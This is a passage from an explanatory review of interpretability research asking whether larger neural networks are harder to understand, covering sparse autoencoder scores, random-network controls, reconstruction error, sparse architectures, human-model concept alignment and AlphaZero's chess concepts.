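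The rule may come from Zipf's law, according to which the *n*th most common item in a collection is about 1/*n* as common as the first. If a dictionary covers the *N* most common concepts, the frequency of the rarest of them should then be proportional to 1/*N*.

Even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Sonnet could list them all. The model may represent the others by combining broader features.

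Using the same dictionary size for a small model and a large one is risky. With a million working features, both dictionaries would mostly cover concepts that appear at least once in about a million tokens. If the large model's extra knowledge is mainly about rarer things, few features would represent it. The two models could then get equal scores because researchers had tested the same common concepts in both.

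### Detection scores

A popular way to score dictionary features is to have a language model sort texts using a description. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, by Paulo and colleagues, calls this detection:

1. A language model reads 40 short excerpts on which the feature is active and writes a description.
2. A judge, also a language model, reads the description and a set of new excerpts. It decides for each excerpt whether the feature is active anywhere in it.
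3. The score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives 0.5.

The researchers tested each feature on 100 excerpts where it was active and 100 where it was not. They drew the active excerpts equally from ten levels of activation strength, which makes the test harder than one that uses only the strongest activations.

| Units | Median detection score |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 16,000 features | 0.70 |
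| Gemma 2 9B, 131,000 features | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B, neurons | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 262,000 features | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, neurons | 0.53 |
| Features with random descriptions | 0.51 |

The feature scores are for SAEs trained on the residual stream, and the neuron scores count only the 32 most active neurons on each token. These neurons scored much lower than the Qwen neurons did in Goodfire's later detection test. But Goodfire had better tools for describing neurons, so the low neuron scores in the table may be partly due to weaker descriptions.

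Better explainers made little difference to the scores of the feature descriptions. On the larger Gemma dictionary, descriptions written by Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.70, compared with 0.74 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.75 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.74 for humans.

An eightfold increase in dictionary size raised the Gemma score by 0.04. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, likewise reports that features generally become more interpretable as dictionaries grow. Its interpretability score also comes from a judge that sorts texts, as *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) explains. But *SAEBench* also found that larger dictionaries can make a concept harder to isolate, as one would expect from splitting. Removing the concept of San Francisco from Sonnet, for example, might require finding eleven features instead of one.

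The table provides little evidence about the effect of model size. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B are almost the same size, yet their best scores differ by 0.09, more than twice the gain from making the dictionary eight times larger. A much smaller model can also score well. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), which draws examples from Llama 3.2 1B, reports a median of 0.75.

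**Feature scores in Gemma 2 9B were lowest in the first few layers and then stayed about level to the end, whereas neuron scores in GPT-2 XL fell with depth.** Paulo and colleagues also measured how easily a judge can recognise a feature's effect on the output, and found higher scores in later layers. *SAEExplainer* used a different test of effects on the output in the same model and found the opposite.

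As in Goodfire's test, the inactive excerpts are random, so a description that is much too broad can still score well. Gao and colleagues give the example of a feature described as "stop" that responds only to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". This problem is more common with narrower features, so part of the gain from bigger dictionaries may come from an easier test.

### Features in networks that have learned nothing

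Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) raise a more serious doubt in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They compared each of five Pythia models, with 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, with versions whose weights were random. One version was the model before any training. In another, they replaced every trained weight with a random number, keeping the average and spread of each set of weights the same. In a third, they did the same but kept the trained vectors that represent individual tokens.

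Heap and colleagues trained an SAE on the residual stream at several layers of each version and tested 100 features per SAE. The judge saw excerpts with some tokens marked and decided whether the marks fitted the feature's description. Paulo and colleagues call this method fuzzing and found that it matches human ratings somewhat better than detection does. Heap and colleagues measured how well the judge separated correctly marked excerpts from incorrectly marked ones, again with 0.5 as chance.

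The random networks scored about as well as the trained ones. Among the smallest models, the random versions scored somewhat lower, but the gap narrowed with size, and at 6.9 billion parameters the two overlapped. The researchers show these scores as curves and do not list them. The test could still detect a failure, since scores were close to chance when the researchers gave a token a new random vector every time it appeared.

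A random network can have features that are easy to describe because it scrambles its input without destroying it. Suppose that the input is a sum of a few directions, each with its own strength:

*h* = *s*₁*d*₁ + *s*₂*d*₂

Multiplying by any matrix *W* gives

*Wh* = *s*₁(*Wd*₁) + *s*₂(*Wd*₂)

The strengths stay the same even though the directions change, so an SAE can often still recover them. Real networks also have steps that are not simple multiplications, but these did not destroy the sparse structure in small experiments either.

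The features in the random networks mostly respond to a single token. One responds to "small", another to "tasks", and a third to "Stark", whether in Tony Stark or in the city name Starkville. These features are easy to describe, even though the networks were never trained.

Trained networks differ from random ones in a way the average score does not show. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activate each feature. This number rose from layer to layer in trained models but stayed low in random ones. The trained 6.9-billion-parameter model also had features that responded to many different tokens and still scored well. The researchers therefore do not conclude that SAEs fail to find learned concepts.

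Earlier controls had looked more reassuring. When Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their one-layer model, they found many single-token features but could make little sense of the rest. This fits the larger gap in small models. Paulo and colleagues compared their SAEs with a random SAE, which scored only 0.54. But they applied the random SAE to a trained model, so the comparison shows that training the SAE matters but doesn't test whether training the model does.

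Given these results, similar scores across model sizes do not show that larger models are as easy to understand as smaller ones. Suppose that features in a 1-billion-parameter model and a 6.9-billion-parameter model both score 0.80. If a random network the size of the larger model also scores 0.80, what the larger model has learned could be much harder to understand without changing the score.

A rising score is not reliable evidence that larger models are easier to understand either. In the Pythia experiments, scores rose with model size in both the trained and the random networks. The dictionaries also grew with the models, since each had 64 times as many features as the residual stream had dimensions. Heap and colleagues suspect that the larger dictionaries had more specific features, which are easier to describe.

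Differences between layers call for the same caution. Scores fell in later layers of the three smallest Pythia models but not in the 1-billion-parameter one. The decline also appeared in the random versions, so unfamiliar learned concepts cannot be the whole explanation. Too little SAE training can also cause a decline. Scores fell sharply with depth in the 1-billion-parameter model when the researchers trained its SAEs on 1 million tokens instead of 100 million.

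### What the dictionary leaves out

Even perfect feature descriptions would cover only the activity that the SAE reconstructs. The remaining activity, the reconstruction error, has no features to score. An SAE is good at capturing patterns that recur and need only a few directions at a time, but it may miss computation that is very rare or uses hundreds of weak directions at once. The average score could therefore stay high while computation that is hard to understand accumulates in the error.

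Very rare features can also go unscored. In a sample of 10 million tokens, 30% of the features in Gemma's larger dictionary were active no more than 200 times, compared with about 10% in the smaller one. Describing and testing a feature takes well over a hundred excerpts in which it is active, so a bigger dictionary has more features that are hard to test.

The clearest evidence about model size concerns reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on increasingly large models that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup. With 32 active features per token, larger models needed bigger dictionaries to reach the same error, and the error fell more slowly as the dictionaries grew. So a dictionary of the same size will miss more of a larger model.

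For GPT-4 itself, they fitted a formula for the error of a fully trained SAE with *n* features, of which *k* are active on each token:

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln *k* − 0.017 ln *n* − 0.042 ln *k* ln *n*) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln *k*)

An error of 1 is no better than always guessing the average activity. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second does not depend on *n*, so it is a floor that no dictionary can get below with the same *k*. For *k* = 32, the formula gives:

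| Features | Part that shrinks | Floor | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 1 million | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 16 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Each doubling of the dictionary removes about 11% of the part that can shrink, so halving that part requires a dictionary about 70 times as large. The team lacked the resources to train the 16-million-feature SAE fully, so an SAE trained like theirs would do somewhat worse than the last row shows.

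In Claude 3 Sonnet, the SAEs explained at least 65% of the variation in activity. The figures for GPT-4 are similar, but the two projects used different kinds of SAE and different numbers of active features. The sizes of the models are also secret, so the similarity is not evidence about the effects of scale.

Another common measure of error can make a dictionary look almost complete. Researchers replace a model's activity with the reconstruction, then compare the damage to the model's predictions with the damage from setting the activity to zero. In the one-layer model, the main SAE preserved 79% of the MLP block's contribution to the model's predictions, and the largest preserved 94.5%. The figure for GPT-4 was 98.2%, even though the same SAE left GPT-4 predicting text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

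The two GPT-4 figures are compatible because setting the residual stream to zero damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. In the one-layer model, the baseline removed only an MLP block, which does less damage. The rise from 94.5% to 98.2% is therefore no evidence that SAEs capture more of larger models.

Gao and colleagues think that some of the activity may be unstructured noise rather than hidden concepts, which would explain why the error has a floor. When they trained SAEs on pure noise, adding features reduced the error much more slowly than it did for GPT-2 small. But the harm to GPT-4's predictions shows that the model uses at least part of what its dictionary misses.

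Depth affects reconstruction error even where it does not affect detection scores. In GPT-2 small, reconstructions got worse through most of the network and improved only in the last two layers, but the damage from using them in place of the real activity kept growing to the end. If the same happens in Gemma 2 9B, the dictionary could be capturing less of what matters in later layers even though detection scores stay level.

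Gao and colleagues also tried a test that penalises both missing activity and wrong descriptions. They predicted each feature's activity from its description alone, rebuilt the residual stream from these predictions, and measured how well the model could still predict text. In GPT-2 small, the descriptions preserved more of this ability than pairs of neighbouring tokens could explain, and larger dictionaries did better. However, the descriptions were only short token patterns, and the team did not report the test for GPT-4. Running the test with better descriptions on several sizes of one model family would show whether people can explain a smaller share of what larger models do.

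## Training experiments that vary size or structure on purpose

Most comparisons of finished models cannot isolate the effect of size, because the models differ in other ways as well.

In a controlled experiment, researchers train models from scratch and change one thing. For example, they can give every model the same random seed and the same data in the same order, and vary only the width. But a wider model usually also performs better, so to separate the effect of width from that of capability, researchers also have to compare models that differ in design but perform equally well.

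### InceptionV1 with a newer design

When Olah, Cammarata and their colleagues first studied InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata has since retrained the network with architectural improvements that became common later. He reports that, with the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons are now easy to interpret. DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了* (2026), a Chinese news article, identifies the newer network as a ConvNeXt with about as many parameters as InceptionV1. The ConvNeXt has residual connections, which add each block's input to its output.

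Cammarata concludes that superposition was the wrong explanation for the unclear neurons. He thinks the old design made the later layers "overflow", and weak tools made them look even worse. But two networks with the same number of parameters can have different numbers of neurons. If the newer design has more neurons, superposition could still explain part of the improvement.

The 99% figure is Cammarata's own report, and DeepTech深科技 noted in mid-October that nobody had independently replicated it. He calls the essay informal and "a working hypothesis". He has put the network's neurons online so other people can rate them, ideally without knowing which design each neuron came from.

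The claim is hard to reconcile with the human tests of vision models. People did worse on ConvNeXt-B than on GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), and ConvNeXt-B's later layers were no easier than its earlier ones. Those tests used a much larger ConvNeXt, sampled units from throughout the network, and measured whether people could predict a unit's response, not whether they could name what it detects. Still, if people can easily say what nearly every last-layer neuron detects, they should do very well on a forced-choice test of those neurons. Nobody seems to have run that test on the two networks' last layers.

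### Coarser concepts in smaller networks

Cammarata also trained versions of the redesigned network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. The smaller versions had coarser concepts, such as a general car neuron where larger versions had many specific ones. If this holds elsewhere, larger networks have finer concepts, but people can understand about the same share of their neurons.

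*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026) reports a more extreme experiment, in which Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The layer has no residual connection, so information could not bypass it. After retraining, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors that had each responded to curves at a particular angle, and two others covered many kinds of circle. If the network had used superposition, each of the ten neurons should instead have responded to a mix of unrelated things.

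This is good evidence that a crowded layer can merge related concepts, but it tests superposition where the theory predicts the least of it. In Elhage and colleagues' toy models, rare concepts shared neurons, while common ones had their own. The squeezed layer is an early one, and curves are common in photographs. Curves also have an obvious broader category to merge into. Squeezing a late layer, where concepts are rarer and more varied, would be a harder test.

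### Recursive generalization

Cammarata thinks most neurons that still look polysemantic result from what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron first responds to one thing, then to something related, then to something related to that. One language-model neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would think them unrelated.

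He interprets the cat-and-car neuron more simply, as a V-shape detector. According to DeepTech深科技, fox faces and some rising flames and jets of water also excite it, while soft, round shapes suppress it.

高 explains how the synthetic images that Olah and colleagues relied on in 2020 could have misled them. The training photographs include many cats and dogs, so a program that searches for the image that most activates a neuron tends to add animal details, even if they are not required to activate it. Cammarata's team constrained the search so that its images activate the neuron more as real photographs do, and also studied what suppresses the neuron.

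The flames are the most persuasive part of this evidence because they have the V shape but include no cat or car. The evidence would be even stronger with a measurement of how well a plain V-shape detector predicts the neuron's response to ordinary photographs.

The description "V shape" covers cats, cars and flames, but no single description covers the "iy" neuron. A person has to list its branches, and could not guess the third from the first two. Recursive generalization can explain why a neuron responds to several things without making its next response any easier to predict.

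Another risk is that people can find a chain of associations between almost any two things after the fact. One check is to look at versions of the model saved during training, where "diy" should start to excite the neuron before "do it yourself" does. Cammarata says he has watched neurons grow this way and has seen the pattern wherever he has looked. Another check would be to retrain the network from different random numbers. If concepts share neurons arbitrarily, the combinations should change from run to run, whereas related concepts should keep ending up together.

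### Changing the activation function

Work on language models had already shown that design affects how readable neurons are. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the usual activation function in the MLP blocks with a softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

SoLU(*x*)ᵢ = *x*ᵢ × *e*^(*x*ᵢ) / Σⱼ *e*^(*x*ⱼ)

The fraction is a neuron's share of the layer's total after exponentiation, so multiplying by it preserves most of a single large value but shrinks several equal ones. With four neurons, (4, 1, 1, 1) becomes about (3.5, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04), while (4, 4, 4, 4) becomes (1, 1, 1, 1). This discourages a model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

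The researchers trained models with the usual activation function and models with SoLU at five sizes, from one layer to 64 layers and 50 billion parameters. Some of them then examined 60 neurons from each model, without knowing which kind of model each neuron came from, and judged whether the examples that activated it most strongly suggested a clear explanation at first glance. They did for 35% of neurons in the ordinary models and 60% in the SoLU models.

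This comparison is unusually valuable because it was blind and included a large model. It is less informative about the effect of size. With 60 neurons per model, a share of 35% has a margin of error of about 12 points, so even a substantial trend from one size to the next could go undetected.

On its own, SoLU made models perform like ordinary ones that were 30% to 50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. This fits the idea that large models depend on superposition and that SoLU removed some of it.

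Adding a normalization step, which rescales the layer's activations, restored performance and kept the gain in readability. But Elhage and colleagues came to suspect that it also allowed superposition to return. When no neuron is strongly active, rescaling can amplify a pattern of weak activations enough for later layers to use it. A person who looks only at each neuron's strongest examples would miss that pattern. SoLU may therefore have made some concepts clearer while hiding others, which could give an auditor false confidence.

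They also doubted that simply making models bigger would help, and thought it more promising to add neurons without making the model larger overall.

### Width against sparsity

*Sparse Transformer*, by Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, describes a stricter way to limit activity. In each MLP layer, only the *K* most active neurons keep their values, and the rest become zero. This removes the weak activations that could otherwise carry hidden patterns.

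The researchers trained 35 small five-layer language models on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. They trained one model for each combination of seven widths and five settings for *K*, including no limit. They used the same data, in the same order, and the same random seed for every model.

They used a detection score for 100 neurons per model, with GPT-4o-mini as both explainer and judge and 20 new excerpts for each neuron.

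| Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | Score (chance is 0.5) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | None | 0.565 | 0.51 to 0.61 |
| 1,024 | None | 0.605 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| 8,192 | None | 0.667 | 0.61 to 0.72 |
| 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 | 0.82 to 0.91 |

Among the dense models (those without a limit), the intervals for neighbouring widths overlap, but the gain of 0.10 from the narrowest to the widest is probably real. Extra width also improved prediction, so the gain across these three rows could come from either width or capability.

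The sparse model predicts text about as well as the dense model with 1,024 neurons per layer but scores 0.26 higher, so better prediction does not explain its lead. Widening the dense model to match the sparse model's width adds only 0.06. The researchers credit sparsity because limiting the activity at that width adds the other 0.20, or about three quarters of the lead.

However, the researchers report no score for a model that is both narrow and sparse, so sparsity may work this well only when a model has plenty of neurons that can specialise. The test may also be easier for sparse neurons, as it may be for the narrow features in large dictionaries. The researchers also examined 20 of the sparse neurons by hand and could name a concept for each, such as planning verbs, loud noises and the moral at the end of a story.

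Limiting activity makes predictions worse, but extra width can compensate. The researchers fitted a formula to the loss of all their models, where *M* is the number of neurons per layer divided by 256:

loss = 1.696 × *M*^(−0.038) × *K*^(−0.015)

Cutting *K* from 64 to 8 multiplies the formula's last term by 8^0.015, or about 1.03. Making the layer 2.3 times as wide offsets this, which is a modest change if the formula holds for larger models.

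### Squeezing a sparse layer

The researchers then tried to produce polysemantic neurons. They trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to reproduce the output of a sparse layer of 8,192. Each dense neuron drew 80% of its activity from about 150 of the sparse ones. One dense neuron responded to words for parts of the body, verbs that follow "they", words that follow "together", and expressions of time.

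This looks like the opposite of what happened when Cammarata cut a layer to ten neurons, but the two networks had different tasks. Cammarata's network trained from scratch and could learn coarser concepts. The dense layer in *Sparse Transformer* had to copy everything a finished layer did, so it could not drop or merge concepts as easily.

That difference probably isn't the whole explanation. The dense model with 1,024 neurons per layer was also trained from scratch, but its neurons scored only 0.605. Either the neurons were mixed, or GPT-4o-mini was too weak to work out what they had in common. Cammarata would presumably suspect the second explanation. The 35 models are public, so his team could examine the same neurons with its newer tools.

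Another result supports him less than it first seems to. Sparse neurons that were often active together tended to spread over the same dense neurons, as one would expect if related concepts share dense neurons. But the researchers measured this by averaging the dense layer's activity over the texts on which each sparse neuron was active. Two sparse neurons that are active on the same texts will have similar averages whatever the dense layer does, so the method itself produces some of the overlap.

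### Models made mostly of zeros

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) limited the connections between neurons. They trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many parts of the network.

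Their measure of interpretability is the size of the circuit that performs a task. They wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a piece of text that opened with a double quotation mark should close with a single or a double one. For each task, they did the following:

1. They searched for the smallest set of neurons and other components that still does the task well, fixing all the others at their average activation.
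2. They counted the nonzero weights that connect the components in this set.
3. They took the geometric mean of the counts for all 20 tasks, so that one huge circuit would not dominate the result.

Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value from there.

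A small circuit can still be hard to read, so the team also chose three that looked simple and studied them by hand, spending about a day on each. In their account of how a model counts nested brackets, the model averages a signal over all the preceding text. They predicted that a long list would dilute this signal and cause mistakes. Long lists did cause these mistakes, and dense models of similar ability made them too.

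Gao and colleagues found that at a fixed model size, removing more weights made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Widening the model improved this trade-off, and when the number of nonzero weights stayed the same, circuits became smaller and predictions better. A wider model has more ways to place the same number of connections, and each neuron has fewer of them.

However, the larger model has more neurons but no more working connections, whereas an ordinary model gains both as it grows. Gao and colleagues struggled to keep their models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Even below that size, the circuits for harder tasks often spread concepts over several components that also served other functions, though less than in dense models.

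*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of whole circuits. It finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, which is not true of the dense comparison models.

### Size, design and the limits of small models

In these experiments, extra width either helped or did no visible harm, so width alone probably did not cause the low explanation scores of large language models in 2023. More layers, more data, the older design or the tools could have caused them. Design had a larger effect than width where researchers measured both. In *Sparse Transformer*, limiting activity improved the scores more than making the layers 32 times as wide.

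But using the same training data for every model favours the wider ones in this comparison. A model trained only on children's stories has a limited number of concepts to learn, however wide it is. In the widest of the sparse models, 23% of the neurons were almost never active, perhaps because there was little left for them to represent. Companies usually train larger models on more text about more subjects, so the number of concepts may grow as fast as the number of neurons.

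Longer training could also matter. Gao and colleagues found that more training data improved prediction but generally made circuits larger. In vision, the units of a ResNet-50 became less consistent over most of training while accuracy rose. Frontier models train for far longer than any model in these experiments.

The clearest designs may also fail to spread because they need so much computation. Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. They hope instead to build some as capable as GPT-3, a model from 2020, and look for mechanisms that also occur in ordinary models. By contrast, developers adopted the changes Cammarata credits in InceptionV1 to make networks perform better, and clearer neurons were a side effect. 高 says he told readers that better-performing models are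 easier to interpret. His preliminary audits of large language models are consistent with this, but the survey of 835 vision models found the reverse.

Small models also lack some of what people most want to understand. The sparse neurons trained on children's stories mostly detect word patterns, simple story conventions and characters' states. The researchers acknowledge that models this small can't reason abstractly or hold knowledge of the wider world. Gao and colleagues say that more capable models might perform complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture. If so, a cleaner design would not be enough to make them understandable.

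## Whether the gap between human and model concepts widens with ability

A unit can respond consistently to something that people have no concept of. For example, a unit in a chess program might be active when, and only when, a slow regrouping of pieces will give an advantage 15 moves later. The positions that activate it would look unrelated to a player who lacks that concept. A forced-choice test could not distinguish this unit from one that responds to an arbitrary mixture, because people would do badly on both.

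The conceptual gap is the extent to which a model's concepts differ from the ones people have or can readily learn. Olah's curve predicts that the gap narrows as models approach human ability and widens once they pass it. Researchers have looked for the gap in how networks group objects, which parts of a picture they rely on, and the ideas behind superhuman chess play. Most of these studies compare whole layers with people, so they are evidence about which concepts a model has, but not about whether each concept has its own unit.

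### The odd-one-out task

Colin and colleagues used the odd-one-out task to compare six vision transformers with people. If someone sees a cat, a dog and a candelabra and picks the candelabra, they must consider the cat and the dog the most similar pair. With enough of these choices, researchers can work out which objects people group together without asking them to explain why. Martin Hebart and colleagues collected 1.46 million choices from 5,301 online workers, using THINGS, a collection of pictures of 1,854 kinds of object.

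A network can take the same test. It turns each picture into a vector *x*, and the similarity of two pictures is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

similarity = (*x*₁ · *x*₂) / (‖*x*₁‖ ‖*x*₂‖)

The two most similar pictures form a pair, and the third is the network's odd one out. If the similarity is 0.8 for the cat and dog, 0.2 for the cat and candelabra, and 0.3 for the dog and candelabra, the odd one out is the candelabra. The network's agreement with people is the share of triplets on which its odd one out matches the person's.

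Guessing the odd one out of three objects gives an accuracy of 33.3%. No network can reach 100%, because people disagree about triplets such as a knife, a table and a candelabra. If half of them pick the table, 30% the knife and 20% the candelabra, even the best answer matches only half of the responses. Hebart and colleagues collected 25 responses to each of 1,000 triplets and estimated that the highest possible accuracy is about 67.2%.

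### Size and accuracy made little difference

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, ran this test on a wide range of vision networks. The correlation between a network's ImageNet accuracy and its agreement with people was only 0.099, so accuracy accounts for about 1% of the variation. Within families of similar networks, the number of parameters made no difference to agreement. The results were the same for two other collections of human judgements, in which people arranged pictures on a screen by similarity.

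The task can detect improvement, because networks with higher ImageNet accuracy did much better on a version based on the broad categories of CIFAR-100, another image collection. More accurate networks were therefore better at sorting pictures into given categories, but not at matching people's sense of which objects are alike.

The training objective affected a network's agreement with people more than its architecture did. Copies of ResNet-50 trained with different objectives differed substantially in this agreement, whereas different architectures trained with the same objective scored about the same, even when their accuracy differed a lot. Among networks that learned without labels, SimCLR and MoCo-v2 agreed with people more than three others that classified pictures better. SimCLR and MoCo-v2 learn to give similar vectors to two versions of the same photograph and different vectors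 to different photographs, while the other three learn only from the matching pairs.

Training data mattered too. Networks trained on captioned images agreed with people more than networks trained on ImageNet did. So did a very large vision transformer trained on JFT-3B, a huge private collection. Networks trained on EcoSet agreed with people less than the ImageNet networks did, even though its makers designed EcoSet partly to bring networks closer to human perception.

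### Human distinctions with the wrong weights

Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested whether the networks contain the distinctions people make but give them too much or too little importance. They multiplied each vector by a matrix *W*, fitted to make the similarities match human choices as closely as possible, and tested the result on objects they had not used to fit *W*.

A made-up example shows what *W* can do. Suppose a network describes each object with two numbers, one for how red it is and one for whether it is edible:

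| | Red | Edible |
|---|---|---|
| Strawberry | 3 | 1 |
| Fire engine | 3 | 0 |
| Banana | 0 | 1 |

The strawberry and the fire engine have a similarity of 0.95, so the banana is the odd one out. If *W* divides the first column, which represents redness, by ten, the strawberry and the banana have a similarity of 0.96, and the fire engine becomes the odd one out. The network already represented the concept of food before this change, but redness had a larger effect on similarity.

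Adjusting the real networks in this way substantially improved their agreement with people, including on the two other collections. Much of the gap therefore came from how the networks weighted their concepts. After the adjustment, accuracy still predicted agreement only weakly (a correlation of 0.222).

All the networks trained on captioned images or JFT-3B then scored between 60% and 61.5%, about 79% to 83% of the way from guessing to the ceiling. The scores were this close even though the captioned collections ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, so Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that more images alone will not close the remaining gap. A statistical model fitted directly to the human choices reached 64%, so better agreement is possible.

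That statistical model describes each object with 45 dimensions that people can name, such as food or vehicles. Most networks handled food and animals well but did worse on sports equipment and royal objects. Networks trained on captioned images or JFT-3B did much better on sports equipment than ImageNet networks. This may be because a bat and a ball look nothing alike but belong to the same game, which captions often mention.

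### What this task cannot detect

THINGS contains only objects with ordinary English names, and the task measures whether a network reproduces the relations people see among them. The task can therefore detect human concepts that a network lacks, but it is a poor way to find concepts that only the network has. A network could agree with people perfectly and still have thousands of these. Fitting *W* makes them harder to notice, because *W* can shrink any direction that people do not use to zero.

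Later work has used more data. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), also co-written by Muttenthaler, draws on 4.7 million responses from 12,340 people. It adjusts a network to match people's uncertainty as well as their choices, so that the network is about as uncertain as people are about the knife, table and candelabra. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) had a vision network make 20 million choices. Researchers can use these to look for the dimensions behind the network's choices instead of starting from human dimensions, though the objects are still ones that people have named.

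There is less evidence about other kinds of model. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Marjieh and others that compared human similarity judgements with networks for images, video, audio and text. The study found only a weak correlation between a network's size and its agreement with people, and did not systematically examine what affects that correlation.

### Which parts of a picture matter

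In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) compared which parts of a picture people and networks use to recognise an object. They found that the gap does widen as networks become more accurate.

The human data come mainly from a game called ClickMe. A player uncovers the parts of a picture that seem most useful, and a partner tries to recognise the object from those parts as quickly as possible. Combining many players' clicks gives a map of which parts matter to people. The researchers made a similar map for each network by measuring how strongly a small change to each pixel affects its answer. They calculated the rank correlation between the two maps and divided it by 0.66, the correlation between two halves of the human players. A score of 100% would mean that a network's map matches the human map as well as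 the two halves of the players match each other.

DenseNet121 scored highest of 84 networks, with 38% agreement, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, agreement fell as accuracy rose. The most accurate, a ConvNeXt that classified 85.8% of ImageNet pictures correctly, scored 22%, no better than BagNet33, which classified 63% correctly.

These scores are low. People tend to click near the middle of a picture, so the researchers averaged all the human maps and used that average to predict where people would click on each picture. The average did at least as well as half of the networks.

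The players' partner in ClickMe was a network, VGG16, so they may have learned to uncover whatever helped VGG16. But Fel and colleagues found the same trade-off in an older version of the game with two human players. They also found it in an experiment where 199 people had 550 milliseconds to decide whether a picture showed an animal, with between 1% and 100% of the important pixels visible.

The 84 networks also differ in design, training method and data. Sensitivity to single pixels is a crude measure that may suit some designs better than others. Fel and colleagues blame the drive for scale, but their main comparison uses accuracy, so it is evidence about capability more than size. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) presents the same finding and is not an independent replication.

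High accuracy doesn't require this drift, however. Fel and colleagues retrained four networks with an added penalty for relying on different parts of a picture than people do. All four were more accurate than versions trained only to classify, and the parts they relied on were closer to those people use. The trade-off probably comes from the ordinary training objective.

### How both results can hold

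The two results conflict less than they seem to because the studies measured different things. The odd-one-out task, where there was no trend with accuracy, depends on where a network places an object, while the maps, where there was a decline, depend on the evidence the network used to place it.

Fel and colleagues found that people concentrate on the parts that make an object useful, such as a shovel's blade, while networks rely more on the surroundings. A network that recognises shovels partly from the soil around them can still group them with rakes and spades, as people do. If a more accurate network relies more on the soil, the map of image regions it uses will look less human, even though its odd-one-out choices stay the same.

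A network can rely on different evidence than people do and still have units that people understand. For example, a unit that responds to the soil around a tool is easy to describe once somebody notices the soil. Units are harder to understand when they represent concepts that people would not recognise even after seeing what activates them, but a network that classifies everyday objects may have few of these.

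### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, is better suited to this question because it plays far beyond human level and learned entirely from games against itself, so nothing in its training data pushed it towards human ideas. Its network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure uses the network to look ahead.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested whether human concepts were present in the network anyway. They used concepts that a program can calculate from a position, such as whether a player has both bishops. Some came from the scoring formula of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and the researchers wrote programs for another 116. For each concept, they fitted a linear probe, which predicts the concept's value from a layer's activations *z*:

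prediction = *w* · *z* + *b*

They fitted *w* and *b* on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested the prediction on other positions. They repeated this for every layer at many stages of training to follow each concept as AlphaZero improved.

For many concepts, the probes did badly until about 32,000 training steps and then improved rapidly. AlphaZero was also getting much stronger around then. The version at 32,000 steps won all 100 of its games against the version at 16,000, but against the version at 64,000 it lost 79, drew 20 and won one. The network's estimate of who is winning came to depend on ideas familiar to chess players, and in a familiar order, with the value of the pieces first and king safety and mobility later. By 128,000 steps, its relative values for the pieces were close to those in chess books.

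Over much of its training, AlphaZero became both stronger and easier to describe in human terms, with no change in architecture or size. Two of the concepts later became harder to detect. The probes for Stockfish's measure of threats improved and then got worse as AlphaZero became stronger still, and Stockfish's score for material (the total value of the pieces) became harder to predict from the later layers after about 100,000 of the million training steps.

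This might be the start of the downward slope that Olah expected. But the probes measure agreement with a formula, and AlphaZero may simply consider things the formula leaves out, without departing from human ideas. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where a probe for Stockfish's overall score was most wrong. In all 12 where the prediction was too favourable to White, Black's queen was about to be captured in an exchange. Stockfish's formula can ignore this because its search handles exchanges separately, whereas AlphaZero's network seems to take the coming capture into account, as a human player would.

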